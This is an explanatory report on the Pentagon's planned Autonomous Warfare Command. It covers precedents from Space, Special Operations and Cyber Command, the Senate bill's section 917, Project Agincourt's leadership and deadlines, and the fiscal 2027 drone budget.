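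On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon announced that Biden had chosen Colorado Springs, citing the need for "peak readiness in the space domain". The DoD Office of Inspector General could not determine why Kendall had made no announcement before then. Government lawyers would not let its investigators interview Kendall or the defence secretary without a Pentagon lawyer in the room, and the inspector general refused that condition. The investigators did find a practical reason to stay in Colorado, as officials at Redstone and computer specialists at Space Command said it would take three to four years to build temporary facilities in Alabama as good as the existing ones.

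Trump reversed Biden's decision on 2 September 2025 and openly linked the move to his debunked claims of election fraud (Space War, *Trump announces US Space Command move to Alabama*, 2025). Colorado sued on 29 October. Its lawyers argue that Trump was punishing the state for its mail-in voting (Alabama Public Radio, 2025) and that the White House failed to notify Congress properly (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Colorado Sues to Stop SPACECOM Move*). In June 2026, the administration asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying that Colorado has no veto over how the administration carries out federal law (Konieczny, *Trump Says Colo. Can't Stop US Space Command HQ Move*, 2026).

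The move has gone ahead in the meantime. By early September 2026, more than 140 people, about a tenth of the command's staff, were working in Huntsville, and the Pentagon wanted more than 900 there by fiscal year 2028, according to Prokerala's *US accelerates Space Command headquarters move*. Musick's *Space Command hits Redstone staffing goal 6 weeks early with 200-plus personnel* (2026) reported that the number had passed 200 by November. The command eventually wants 1,800 people in Huntsville, in a permanent headquarters due in 2031, according to Axios' *Space Command moves into first Redstone building* (2026). That would be twelve years after the command opened. General Stephen Whiting, the current commander, says the move has not harmed readiness, but he is in charge of carrying it out and would be unlikely to say otherwise.

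Space Command kept operating during the dispute, and Dickinson reached full capability ahead of the original schedule. The dispute mainly harmed civilian hiring and the construction of a permanent building. AutoWarCom could likewise open in borrowed offices. But if the Pentagon leaves the permanent site undecided, states will compete for the jobs, and civilians with good prospects in the drone industry may be slow to join a headquarters that could move across the country.

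### Comparing the timetables

Space Command took almost exactly five years to go from Trump's order to full capability.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Trump orders the command | 18 December 2018 | |
| The command opens | 29 August 2019 | About 8 months |
| Initial operational capability | August 2021 | About 24 months |
| Full operational capability | 15 December 2023 | About 28 months |

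The Pentagon has allowed AutoWarCom about 12 months from Hegseth's announcement to initial operational capability. Space Command needed about 32 months from Trump's order to reach the same milestone. At that pace, AutoWarCom would reach that milestone in about May 2029 and full capability in autumn 2031.

Space Command's timeline is only a rough guide, because commands set their own tests for both milestones. The Pentagon could define AutoWarCom's "minimum version" modestly enough to meet almost any date. The coronavirus pandemic, which began about six months after Space Command opened, may also have slowed it down.

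In other ways Space Command had the easier start. Its headquarters was formed from the Joint Force Space Component Command, which already directed space operations for Strategic Command, and much of that work continued under the new name. AutoWarCom's nearest equivalent is Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, the former DAWG, which has mostly tested drones and worked with the companies that make them. Space Command could also use the communications networks of Northern Command, which is also based in Colorado Springs.

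Four months after Space Command opened, it also gained a military service dedicated to supplying it with trained people and satellites. No one is planning a similar service for drones, so AutoWarCom would have to get its drone units from services that also want them for their own formations.

Trump's memo gave Space Command no role in large-scale equipment purchases, whereas AutoWarCom's approved mission includes building and sustaining cheap drones in large numbers. Space Command's staff could start work in 2019 with satellites already in orbit, and Dickinson could declare the command fully operational without waiting for manufacturers to deliver anything. The Pentagon has yet to buy most of the drones that AutoWarCom is supposed to provide.

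## What "service-like authorities" would let the command do

An ordinary combatant commander cannot buy drones in bulk. He can tell the defence secretary each year what his forces lack and send Congress a list of things the budget left out, but a service normally places the order. A service also pays for his headquarters. The Air Force covers Central Command's, in Florida, and the Army covers European Command's, in Germany.

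The reason is partly legal. Contracting officers sign for the government under authority delegated from the head of an agency, which in the Pentagon usually means the defence secretary or the civilian secretary of a military department. Each military department also has an acquisition executive, a senior official who supervises its weapons programmes, but Central Command has no equivalent.

The services control careers too. A combatant commander trains his assigned units to fight together, but the Army decides which specialties to teach its soldiers and convenes the boards that choose its next colonels. An officer who spends six years on drones and impresses a joint commander can still be passed over if the Army's board prefers officers who have led infantry companies.

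Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have some of these powers. The term "service-like authorities" has no fixed legal meaning, though, and Congress has given a different set to each of the two commands that already have them.

### Special Operations Command

Congress ordered the creation of Special Operations Command in November 1986, against the Pentagon's wishes. Many members thought the services had neglected their commandos, and they did not trust the services to start paying for them properly. Section 167 of title 10 therefore lets the commander prepare a budget for special operations forces, control how it is spent, and buy equipment as the head of an agency would. His staff includes an acquisition executive.

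Special operations funding falls under Major Force Program 11, one of a dozen or so categories into which the Pentagon sorts its budget by purpose. A separate category makes it easy for Congress to see whether the Pentagon is cutting that funding to pay for something else.

The Pentagon was slow to give the commander control of the money, and Congress passed further legislation to insist on it. In January 1989 William Taft, the deputy defence secretary, agreed to give the commander control of most of the money from October 1990, nearly four years after the original law.

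Special Operations Command now spends roughly $14 billion a year, but it may use its buying powers only for things "peculiar" to special operations. The services supply everything else and pay the troops. For a gunship, for example, the Air Force provides a C-130J transport aircraft, and the command pays for the guns and sensors, which the rest of the Air Force doesn't need.

This rule would be hard to copy for AutoWarCom. Commandos mostly need unusual versions of ordinary equipment, which gives a natural way to divide the cost, but an Army battalion and a drone command might want the same quadcopter. Defining "peculiar" as anything without a crew would let AutoWarCom buy nearly every drone in the military, while limiting the term to drones that no service wants would let it buy hardly any.

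Special Operations Command runs its own advanced schools but has less influence over careers. Its commander monitors promotions and coordinates with the services about assignments and pay, but the services decide whom to promote. He doesn't usually command his forces in battle. Under section 167, the regional commander directs a special operations mission in his area unless the president or the defence secretary orders otherwise.

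### Cyber Command

Cyber Command gained its powers more gradually. It began in 2010 as a sub-unified command inside Strategic Command. In 2015 Congress temporarily allowed it to buy up to $75 million of equipment and services a year, supervised by an acquisition executive. A year later Congress added section 167b to title 10, which required a full combatant command for cyber operations. Much of the section's wording came from the special operations law. Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018.

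Even then, the services held most of the money for the cyber teams. Cyber Command's own budget was around $600 million a year, and its commander had to negotiate with each service over what its teams would buy. In December 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to give the commander direct control of the budget for training, equipping and running those teams. The change took full effect in March 2024, when Congress passed that year's appropriations, nearly six years after Cyber Command became a full combatant command. It put more than $2 billion a year under the commander's control.

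The services still recruit the cyber specialists, and the quality of their training has varied. In November 2025 the Pentagon approved a plan to give Cyber Command more say over how the services recruit, train and assign them, which suggests that control of the budget had not solved the staffing problem.

Unlike Special Operations Command, Cyber Command normally directs its own teams in operations, even when they support a regional commander. Networks cross regional boundaries, and an attack on a server in one country may affect users in another. A drone, by contrast, operates in a particular place, usually among a regional commander's other forces.

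### What the Senate bill would add

The most detailed proposal for a drone command's powers is section 917 of S. 4784, the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the bill and, according to Breaking Defense, approved it by 18 votes to 9. The committee's chairman, the Mississippi Republican Roger Wicker, reported it to the full Senate on 15 June 2026.

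The text, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces, calls the new headquarters the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, or RASCOM. It predates Hegseth's announcement, so the Pentagon may ask for something different. The president "may" establish the command. Nearby sections of the same bill say that he "shall" establish Southern Command and Indo-Pacific Command, both of which already exist. (The drone section would take the number 167a, which once belonged to Joint Forces Command's buying powers.)

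This is how the three commands compare, with AutoWarCom standing in for RASCOM:

| Power | Special Operations Command | Cyber Command | AutoWarCom, if section 917 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Commander prepares and controls it | Commander controls it for the cyber teams | A separate category, with no stated control over spending |
| Buying | Equipment peculiar to special operations | Equipment peculiar to cyber operations | Contracts up to $20 million and catalogue orders, if the secretary delegates the power |
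| Testing | Its own equipment | Its own equipment | Drone programmes across the services |
| Training | Runs its own advanced schools | Sets standards for the teams | Runs joint training, while service components run training pipelines |
| Personnel | Monitors careers, but services promote | Monitors careers, but services promote | Service components must offer drone careers and promotion tracks |
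| Command in combat | Only if the president or secretary orders it | Normally directs its own teams | Only if the regional commander agrees or the secretary orders it |

The Senate's proposal would give the command less authority to buy equipment than Special Operations Command has. The secretary could let the commander sign contracts for small numbers of drones for experiments, tests, prototypes and "initial fielding", but each contract would be capped at $20 million, enough for 400 drones at $50,000 each. The section does not require an acquisition executive.

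The cap does not cover purchases from the marketplaces and catalogues where the services list drones at agreed prices. Once the Army had listed an attack drone, AutoWarCom could order as many as it could afford. The committee seems to have wanted a command that tries out new designs in small batches and then orders proven ones from a catalogue. In June, committee staff told reporters about "limited acquisition authorities" for buying drones from the marketplaces, DefenseScoop reported.

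Section 917, the budget provision, would create a major force program for drones, covering everything needed to raise, train, equip and sustain the forces. But it omits the most important provision in the special operations law, which puts the commander in charge of spending. The secretary could give AutoWarCom's commander that authority, or could leave the services in control of the money listed under the command's heading. Billions of dollars could be at stake, since the Pentagon's request for DAWG alone was about four times what Special Operations Command spends.

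RASCOM would be the main authority for operational tests of drone programmes, and could set up test ranges and issue its own reports on whether a drone works in the field. Neither older command has such a role across the whole department. The Pentagon's independent testing office would still oversee the programmes on its own list.

The committee also went further than the older laws on careers. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each have to set up a component with drone specialities, training and a promotion track. Myers and Tucker reported that Hegseth had promised a component from every service. The bill, however, leaves out the Space Force and the Coast Guard. It also excludes space systems and autonomous cyber tools from the command's work.

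Committee staff expected the services to eventually take back the job of raising drone forces, but Section 917 sets no date or procedure for that. Its closest provision is a yearly report to Congress, for about five years, which must include any problems between the command and the services over funding.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate has struggled to start debating the bill. On 14 July 2026, a motion to limit debate on taking it up got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. The majority leader, John Thune, kept the option of another vote. The last action listed in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is another motion to take up the bill, on 27 July.

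Democrats blocked the bill because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and drones had little to do with it. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed, also because of the war. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Senate Republican leaders say they do not have the votes to pass that act.

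The House and Senate must agree on one text before the bill can become law, so section 917 could still change or be dropped. Vincent reported that the 30 November memo requires Project Agincourt to confer with Congress on "acquisition and service-like authorities" by 31 December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Congress often finishes the defence act in December, but a request made at the end of the month will probably have to wait for the next year's act. On the usual schedule, that act would pass in December 2027, about two months after AutoWarCom's deadline.

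### What Hegseth could do without Congress

If Congress does not legislate, the memo's fallback is that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That covers only powers Hegseth already has.

Title 10 lets the defense secretary act through almost anyone he chooses in the department, unless a law forbids it. He can tell the services which units to assign to AutoWarCom. He can also order them to follow its technical standards, send people to its courses and open career fields for drone operators. If a service delays, he can overrule it.

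AutoWarCom could also do some buying of its own, within limits. Transportation Command has its own contracting office, which hires commercial ships and aircraft under authority delegated inside the Pentagon. Hegseth could probably give AutoWarCom a similar office or lend it contracting officers from DIU. But the Pentagon would have to explain how this fits with the role of the unmanned systems portfolio manager, who has had the power to direct most drone purchases since June. It may be simplest for AutoWarCom to tell the manager what it wants and for the manager to have the services buy it, in which case AutoWarCom would need few buying powers of its own.

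Control over money is the hardest authority to delegate because Congress provides funds to particular accounts for particular purposes. Hegseth cannot give AutoWarCom an Army account to spend as it likes. He can move limited sums between accounts for needs more urgent than the original ones, but not to pay for something Congress has refused to fund. He could create a drone category in the Pentagon's internal budget plans without a new law. This would make the spending easier to see, but the money would still belong to the services.

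Hegseth also cannot make AutoWarCom's commander responsible for promotions, because the law has the secretaries of the military departments convene officer promotion boards. He can approve instructions telling those boards to value drone experience, which might have much the same effect. The law also establishes the independent testing office, so he could let AutoWarCom run tests but could not give it the final say on every programme.

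Section 125 of title 10 also stops the secretary from moving a substantial function out of an office to which Congress has assigned it. In wartime, however, the president can transfer functions, even basic ones of the services, if he decides that hostilities make it necessary. The transfer can last until he decides that the hostilities are over. Trump could in principle use the war with Iran to give AutoWarCom part of the Army's or Navy's job. That would be a very aggressive reading of an emergency power, because the command is meant to outlast the war, and it would still not transfer the funding.

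Delegation could probably give AutoWarCom enough authority to open on time, but it would be a poor foundation for the command Hegseth described, because the next defence secretary could revoke it all with a memo. The services know this, so an Army general deciding whether to send AutoWarCom his best people may reasonably wonder whether it will still have these powers in 2029.

### Who would command the drones in battle

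The Pentagon has not clearly said whether AutoWarCom would fight with drones or only prepare them for other commands. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) described its focus as "advancing operational autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services", which sounds like preparing drones for others to use. Its approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could describe either role.

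In a press release quoted by Common Dreams, Wicker described the Senate's version as a way to "standardize the way the entire armed services use unmanned systems in combat". His bill is more limited. It makes the commander responsible for using drones "through other combatant commands", and bars the commander from controlling operations in another command's area unless that command's leader hands over control or the defence secretary directs it.

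Suppose Indo-Pacific Command needs long-range attack drones to sink ships near Taiwan. Under section 917, AutoWarCom would write the tactics and help raise the units. It would also create and pay for a sub-unified command to bring the drones into Indo-Pacific Command's plans. But Admiral Paparo or his successor would have operational control and decide when to launch the drones and at which ships.

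The bill's opponents still worry about this arrangement. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), sent to the committee's leaders on 6 July, argues that a drone command would separate drones from the commanders responsible for winning the fight. It quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who heads the association's research institute, warning of a new "seam in command and control" that an enemy could exploit.

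The letter overstates what the bill would do. It quotes section 917 as giving the commander "all functions relating to robotic and autonomous systems" but leaves out the next words, which limit these to functions "assigned by the Secretary of Defense". It also omits the rule against commanding forces in another commander's area. Under that rule, a regional commander could send a drone and a crewed fighter on the same mission without asking AutoWarCom.

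Part of the objection still holds. The sub-unified commands would take their orders from the regional commander and their money from AutoWarCom. If the commander wanted to use up his attack drones in the first week of a war and AutoWarCom wanted to keep some back to improve the software, each would have leverage over the unit. The regional commander should win that argument in wartime, but AutoWarCom would decide what to send him next. Components already answer to both a joint commander and their parent service, so the problem isn't new, though AutoWarCom would add another headquarters.

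There is also a case for letting AutoWarCom command some drones itself. If long-range drones are scarce and both Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command want them, one headquarters could hold a reserve and move it quickly between regions. The case is much weaker for small drones, because a platoon can decide when to fly its own quadcopter without direction from a four-star general. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told the magazine Responsible Statecraft, in the article that Common Dreams republished, that many future systems will be part of a soldier's personal equipment.

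Trump and Hegseth can decide without Congress whether AutoWarCom has a reserve of its own or only supplies other commands. The president assigns the command's missions and the defence secretary assigns its forces, so they could set up either arrangement on the day it opens. If section 917 became law first, AutoWarCom would supply other commands by default, and the secretary would have to order any exception.

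## Project Agincourt, the team that is to build the command

Hegseth has given the detailed planning of AutoWarCom to Project Agincourt, a team with one year to set up the headquarters. Its chief executive is Owen West, a civilian, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a serving Navy SEAL. Hegseth called the arrangement a "unique CEO-COO partnership", according to The Intercept's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarises.

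### The two leaders

West is a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader at Goldman Sachs. In Trump's first term he was the assistant defence secretary for special operations, an official who helps oversee how Special Operations Command uses its service-like authorities to train and equip its forces. In the second term he worked at the Pentagon for the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting programme, and then ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which previously housed Replicator. He cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three, covering drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", which are networks that pass targets from sensors to weapons.

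West has not resigned from DIU. Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* that West's deputy, Travis Metz, was filling in as acting director. Metz is a former venture capital investor who had been running Drone Dominance, Hegseth's programme for buying small drones.

Strasiser is a senior chief petty officer, the second-highest enlisted grade in the Navy. He led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, better known as SEAL Team Six. He was also the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*. Enlisted sailors very rarely help design a four-star headquarters. Hegseth seems to have chosen Strasiser because he has built drones and knows how troops use them. Hegseth told the Quantico audience that West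 would handle "strategic risk, resources, and scale", while Strasiser would focus on operational problems and "the realities of employment in combat", Vincent reported.

The two men also direct the office of the unmanned systems portfolio manager, which Hegseth created in June. That office formally leads Project Agincourt. Under Hegseth's memo, West therefore oversees the Pentagon's drone purchases, tests a new way of buying drones, and prepares the command.

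Combining the jobs helps because West can order a service to buy a drone that AutoWarCom will need without waiting for the command to exist. But it also gives him a stake in how the Pentagon divides buying powers between his present office and AutoWarCom, which he has to help decide. Hegseth could avoid the problem by folding the office into the command in October 2027, but he has not announced that he will.

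West's reporting line has changed since June, when the portfolio manager answered to Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary. An official told Vincent in October that West would report directly to Hegseth, and in December Vincent described both West and Strasiser as doing so. Reporting to Hegseth should help them with reluctant generals, though it is unclear whether Feinberg still settles disputes between the manager and the services.

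The 90-day deadline for listing every programme in the portfolio probably also runs from West's appointment. If the count starts on 30 September, the list is due on 29 December.

Little is public about the rest of the team. Bonnie Evangelista, a career contracting official, leads its procurement, according to sources cited in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026). Her online profile lists "pushing the boundaries of acquisition authorities" among her duties. She previously helped found the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, where companies pitch AI and data products to the Pentagon in short videos. Officials assess the pitches in advance, so a military buyer who likes one can move to a contract without a new competition.

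### The name

An English army under Henry V beat a larger French one at the Battle of Agincourt, in northern France, in 1415. Hegseth said the French fought "in their legacy armor" and lost to "a new technology", the longbow. He compared cheap drones to the longbows and expensive older weapons to the armoured knights.

English archers had already used the longbow in large numbers to beat the French at Crécy in 1346, almost seventy years before Agincourt. The ground at Agincourt also helped them, since the French men-at-arms had to cross a ploughed, rain-soaked field, packed between two woods. And although longbows were cheap, a good archer had to practise from boyhood. The archers' long training suits Hegseth's plan better than the part of the story he told. It supports his promise of careers for drone operators, and it matches the Senate staffer's complaint about Replicator, which bought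 drones faster than anyone could build units around them.

Vincent pointed out that France won the war, which Hegseth had left out. England held much of northern France after Agincourt, and in 1420 a treaty made Henry heir to the French throne. But by 1453 the English had lost everything except Calais. In the last major battle, at Castillon, French cannon broke an English army attacking a fortified camp.

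England's eventual defeat in the Hundred Years' War is a weak argument against the command. England lost for many reasons, including money and the loss of its Burgundian allies, and organising the archers differently would not have prevented it. But the war does show the danger of relying on one weapon. The French found better ways to fight archers, and in the 1440s Charles VII set up permanent, regularly paid companies of soldiers and invested heavily in artillery. Hegseth drew much the same lesson from Ukraine when he said that adapting matters more than any one type of drone.

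As an Army major in 2016–17, Mahoney had already used the battle to study how crewed and uncrewed systems might fight together, in a paper titled *The Lessons of Agincourt and their Application to the Future of Warfare*. He gave less credit to any single weapon, and argued that a force can beat an opponent with more firepower if its systems are valuable to its own side but poor targets for the enemy, and if other troops and long-range fire protect them.

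### "Warfighting acquisition"

Hegseth set up the project in a 30 September memo titled *Project Agincourt: Pathway to the Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wrote that the portfolio manager would team operators with "innovators and competitive manufacturers" and push "decisions and dollars to the edge of our operational forces". This was meant to produce a repeatable way of buying, whose output is "not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt in combat".

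The ability to adapt is a different aim from Replicator's, and it is much harder to measure. Kathleen Hicks promised that Replicator would deliver a number of drones by a set date, so outsiders could judge the programme by counting them.

In an open letter to the joint force and industry in October, West and Strasiser said they would measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution that the Pentagon can scale up, not by "paperwork milestones", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a news item based on the department's release. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision".

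(The label can mislead. In November 2025 Hegseth had already renamed the Pentagon's whole purchasing system the "Warfighting Acquisition System" and told the services to buy faster. Project Agincourt's version is narrower and more radical, because it would bring front-line units into the purchase itself.)

### A jammed drone, twice

Suppose an Army company in the Middle East flies small reconnaissance drones, and one week half of them start losing their radio link a few kilometres out. The crews first try fixes that don't require buying anything, such as changing channels, flying lower, or putting the ground antenna on a hill. If none of those work, they need a different radio.

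In the ordinary process, the company reports the problem and asks for help. Its request goes up through brigade and division, and each headquarters has to agree that the need is real and urgent. Army staff in Washington then check whether other units have the same trouble and whether the Army already owns a radio that would work. If it doesn't, officials must take money from something else, because the Army starts planning its budget about two years before spending it and nobody will have set aside funds for this radio.

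Next, the office that manages the drone negotiates with the manufacturer, which may own the design and be the only company that can change it. Engineers test whether the new radio is secure, whether it interferes with friendly equipment, and whether the drone still flies properly with the extra weight. Finally, the Army ships the radios and trains the crews.

Each of these steps has a purpose, but together they can take many months, even on the faster route the Pentagon has long used for urgent needs it can meet in under two years. The enemy may need only a few weeks to start jamming the new radio too.

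In July 2025 Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves, including commercial models. The company's brigade might therefore buy a few drones that use another frequency, but it would have more trouble replacing the radios in hundreds of drones that the Army had bought centrally.

Under Project Agincourt's model, the same company would work with engineers and manufacturers from the start, and someone much closer to it would decide and pay. Ukraine already lets front-line units choose many of their own drones. But the Pentagon has released few details, as The Intercept noted, and public accounts of the plan leave a gap at every step:

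| Step | What the plan promises | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Report the jamming | Crews work directly with engineers and manufacturers | Which units get this help, and whether the engineers go into the combat zone |
| Choose a new radio | The decision moves towards the front | Whether the company's own commanders, Central Command or West's office decides |
| Pay for it | Money moves towards the front | Which account it comes from, how much a unit can spend, and who signs the contract |
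| Test it | Troops test in combat where feasible | How well the radio must work beforehand, and who can stop the test |
| Supply other units | The solution must be scalable | Who decides that one company's radio suits everyone else |
| Judge the result | Speed is the measure | When the clock starts and stops |

Payment is probably the hardest step, because a company commander normally has no authority to sign a contract with a radio manufacturer. One solution could be to list radios in an online marketplace at agreed prices and give each unit a sum to spend there. Evangelista's experience with Tradewinds would help, and the portfolio manager already runs the drone marketplaces. A marketplace would work well for radios that have already been designed, but it would be less useful to a unit facing a new kind of jamming, since the radio it needs would not be listed yet.

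The Pentagon's authority is clearest for the step of supplying other units, because the portfolio manager's existing powers cover it. But the manager's common technical standards may interfere with local decisions. If thirty companies choose thirty different radios, each may overcome the jamming in its own area, but the Army will have to stock thirty sets of spare parts and keep the radios from jamming one another. If West's office insists on a common radio, the companies will again have to wait for a decision from Washington.

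Speed is also an incomplete measure of success. A radio that arrives in ten days and works for a week would score better than one that takes a month and works for a year. The measure leaves out cost as well, although Hegseth insists in his memo on staying "on the right side of the cost exchange". West and Strasiser could address both problems by also publishing how long each solution lasted and what it cost.

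Critics are more worried about fraud and waste. Two former officials told The Intercept that the arrangement was likely to produce contracting fraud and technical failures, Bot Mutiny reported, and one former official predicted "a fiasco financially". These are forecasts by anonymous sources, and the published account does not explain how the fraud would happen. But the arrangement could plausibly make fraud easier. The ordinary process separates the unit that wants a radio from the official who signs the contract and the engineers who test it, partly so that no one person can steer money to a friend. A small team that does all three jobs alongside the manufacturer's staff has fewer such checks, and auditors would have to track many small, hurried purchases.

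Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, went further, telling The Intercept that "by Secretary Hegseth's own admission" the command's purpose was to cut out oversight by using untested weapons in combat. None of Hegseth's quoted remarks amounts to that admission. He wants faster purchases and suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible. That is a reason for concern about oversight, but it does not show that he set out to remove it.

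The risk also varies with the purchase. If a new radio fails, the company keeps losing some reconnaissance drones, but a faulty update to the software that chooses targets could kill the wrong people. A sensible version of the model would let a unit approve the radio quickly and send the targeting software through a slower review. West and Strasiser have not announced which purchases would get the slower review.

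### The deadlines

West and Strasiser set out their schedule in the memo of 30 November, which they addressed to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of defence agencies. Vincent reported these dates:

- **4 December 2026:** send the joint force guidance on carrying out the plan, and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers
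- **7 January 2027:** nominate the commander
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability

Only the first date had passed by 5 December, and there was no public confirmation that the team had met it. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence of a delay, because both tasks involve internal documents that the Pentagon may not publish. West and Strasiser gave themselves just four days, so they had probably drafted the guidance already. The Army did not wait for the guidance. Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that the Army ordered its own autonomous systems command on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech.

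The team can meet the second deadline just by talking to Congress. Congress does not have to agree, because Hegseth can fall back on delegation. The third deadline depends mostly on Hegseth and Trump. Only the last deadline requires a working organisation.

The memo also records official approval of the command's mission, which is essentially to get cheap drones to the forces in large numbers and keep adapting them. Trump still has to formally assign the mission when he establishes the command.

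In its September release, the Pentagon called AutoWarCom the fastest peacetime operational shift in modern military history, but it announced the plan during a war with Iran. The speed may not be a record either, since Space Command opened within a year of Trump's order.

The reported milestones leave a gap of almost nine months, from 7 January to 1 October. In that time the Pentagon would have to find a headquarters, staff it, get components from the services and decide which drone units to assign. The Senate also has to confirm the commander. An officer who took over in March would have about seven months to get the command ready, and West and Strasiser would already have told Congress what powers they wanted for the command.

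## Where the money is to come from

Almost all the new money the Pentagon wanted for drones this year was to come from a bill that Congress now will not pass. In October, when the bill's passage was still in doubt, Myers reported that it included the money to start AutoWarCom.

Fiscal 2027 runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for that year, 44% more than Congress had provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for lawmakers. Of this, $1.1 trillion was to come through ordinary appropriations and $350 billion through a special procedure called reconciliation. (News reports usually give the total as $1.5 trillion, which is rounded and includes defence work outside the Pentagon, such as making nuclear warheads.)

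### What the Pentagon asked for

The largest increase was for DAWG, the drone group that became a joint task force in the autumn. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, which DefenseScoop (2026) calculated as a rise of more than 24,000%.

Only about $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was ordinary money. That alone would have been more than four times DAWG's previous budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls this part "Drone Dominance", which is confusing, because Hegseth's much smaller programme for buying small drones has the same name. The overview divides the money as follows:

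| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying drones for use in the air, on land and at sea | 16.9 |
| Defending more than 250 sites against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics, such as leased storage sites and thousands of container platforms | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Training and organising the people who use them | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the requested money would go to buying drones. The $4.3 billion for people, which the overview calls "force generation", is closest to AutoWarCom's planned job. But the request came five months before Hegseth announced the command, and it has no separate line for a headquarters.

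In the detailed accounts, the whole $53.6 billion is a single line under DAWG, in a research account for prototypes. This would give the Pentagon a lot of freedom to move money between purposes and make it hard for outsiders to see where the money went, especially since further details are classified.

Several totals for the drone budget are in circulation, and two of them look almost the same:

| Total | What it includes | Share that depends on reconciliation |
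|---|---|---|
| $53.6 billion | The "Drone Dominance" request | All of it |
| $54.6 billion | DAWG's whole request | About 98% |
| About $54 billion | Drones across the Pentagon, without defences against enemy drones | At least $39.2 billion |
| About $74 billion | All drone and counter-drone work | At least $53.6 billion |

The $54 billion total, which DefenseScoop found in the budget documents, leaves out the $14.4 billion for defence against drones but adds about $15 billion for drones outside DAWG. That $15 billion probably includes the $2.6 billion the Pentagon wanted for the Air Force's robot wingmen. The $74 billion total seems to add about $20 billion for defence against drones.

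In October Hegseth told an Army conference that he was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. He was almost certainly rounding the $53.6 billion request, which was also reconciliation money, although Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, described the two as separate.

### Appropriations and reconciliation

Congress normally funds the military through an annual appropriations bill. Opponents in the Senate can hold it up unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to move ahead, so the bill usually needs support from both parties.

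A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House and Senate must first agree on a budget resolution, a plan that tells particular committees how much they may add or cut. The armed services committees then write the defence spending provisions, a role that usually belongs to the appropriations committees. Republicans used reconciliation in July 2025 to give the Pentagon money it can commit until fiscal 2029. They used it again in June 2026, but that law provided $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security and nothing for defence, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*.

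Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's comptroller, defended using reconciliation again because the money was for "kind of a one-time plus up" and because reconciliation would give the Pentagon more flexibility about when to commit it. Hegseth also called the drone money a one-time investment.

Senate appropriators disagreed, arguing in their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that steady annual funding gives companies a better reason to invest in production. A company that builds a drone factory needs to know whether the Pentagon will still be buying drones in 2029.

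The appropriators have the better argument on most of the drone request. A one-time payment can reasonably cover containers or a new production line, but operators need pay and training every year. Hegseth's own case for AutoWarCom is that drones quickly become outdated and need constant changes, which would require the military to keep buying them.

### Could the Pentagon spend it well?

Lawmakers also had evidence that the Pentagon was slow to use reconciliation money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. This weakens the claim that reconciliation is the quick way to get drones to the troops. It doesn't show waste, since the Pentagon had several years to use the money and had asked for flexibility.

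The rise would have been very hard for a small organisation to manage. To commit $54.6 billion in one year, DAWG would have had to sign contracts worth about $150 million a day, committing the equivalent of its entire 2026 budget every day and a half. The Pentagon described the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, but even spread over four years, it would come to more than $13 billion a year, about 60 times DAWG's 2026 budget.

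Hurst replied that the services, not DAWG, would carry out many of the programmes. That makes the total more believable, because the services have thousands of contracting staff. But it would also send much of the money through the purchasing offices that Hegseth considers too slow.

The Pentagon's bookkeeping gives lawmakers another reason for caution. The department failed its ninth audit in November, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). A failed audit means that the auditors could not rely on the accounts. It doesn't mean that money was stolen or wasted, although unreliable accounts would make either harder to detect.

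### Where Congress stands in December 2026

The reconciliation bill was in trouble well before the midterm elections. In June, Senate appropriators warned of "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026). By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had published their bills, and none addressed the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026).

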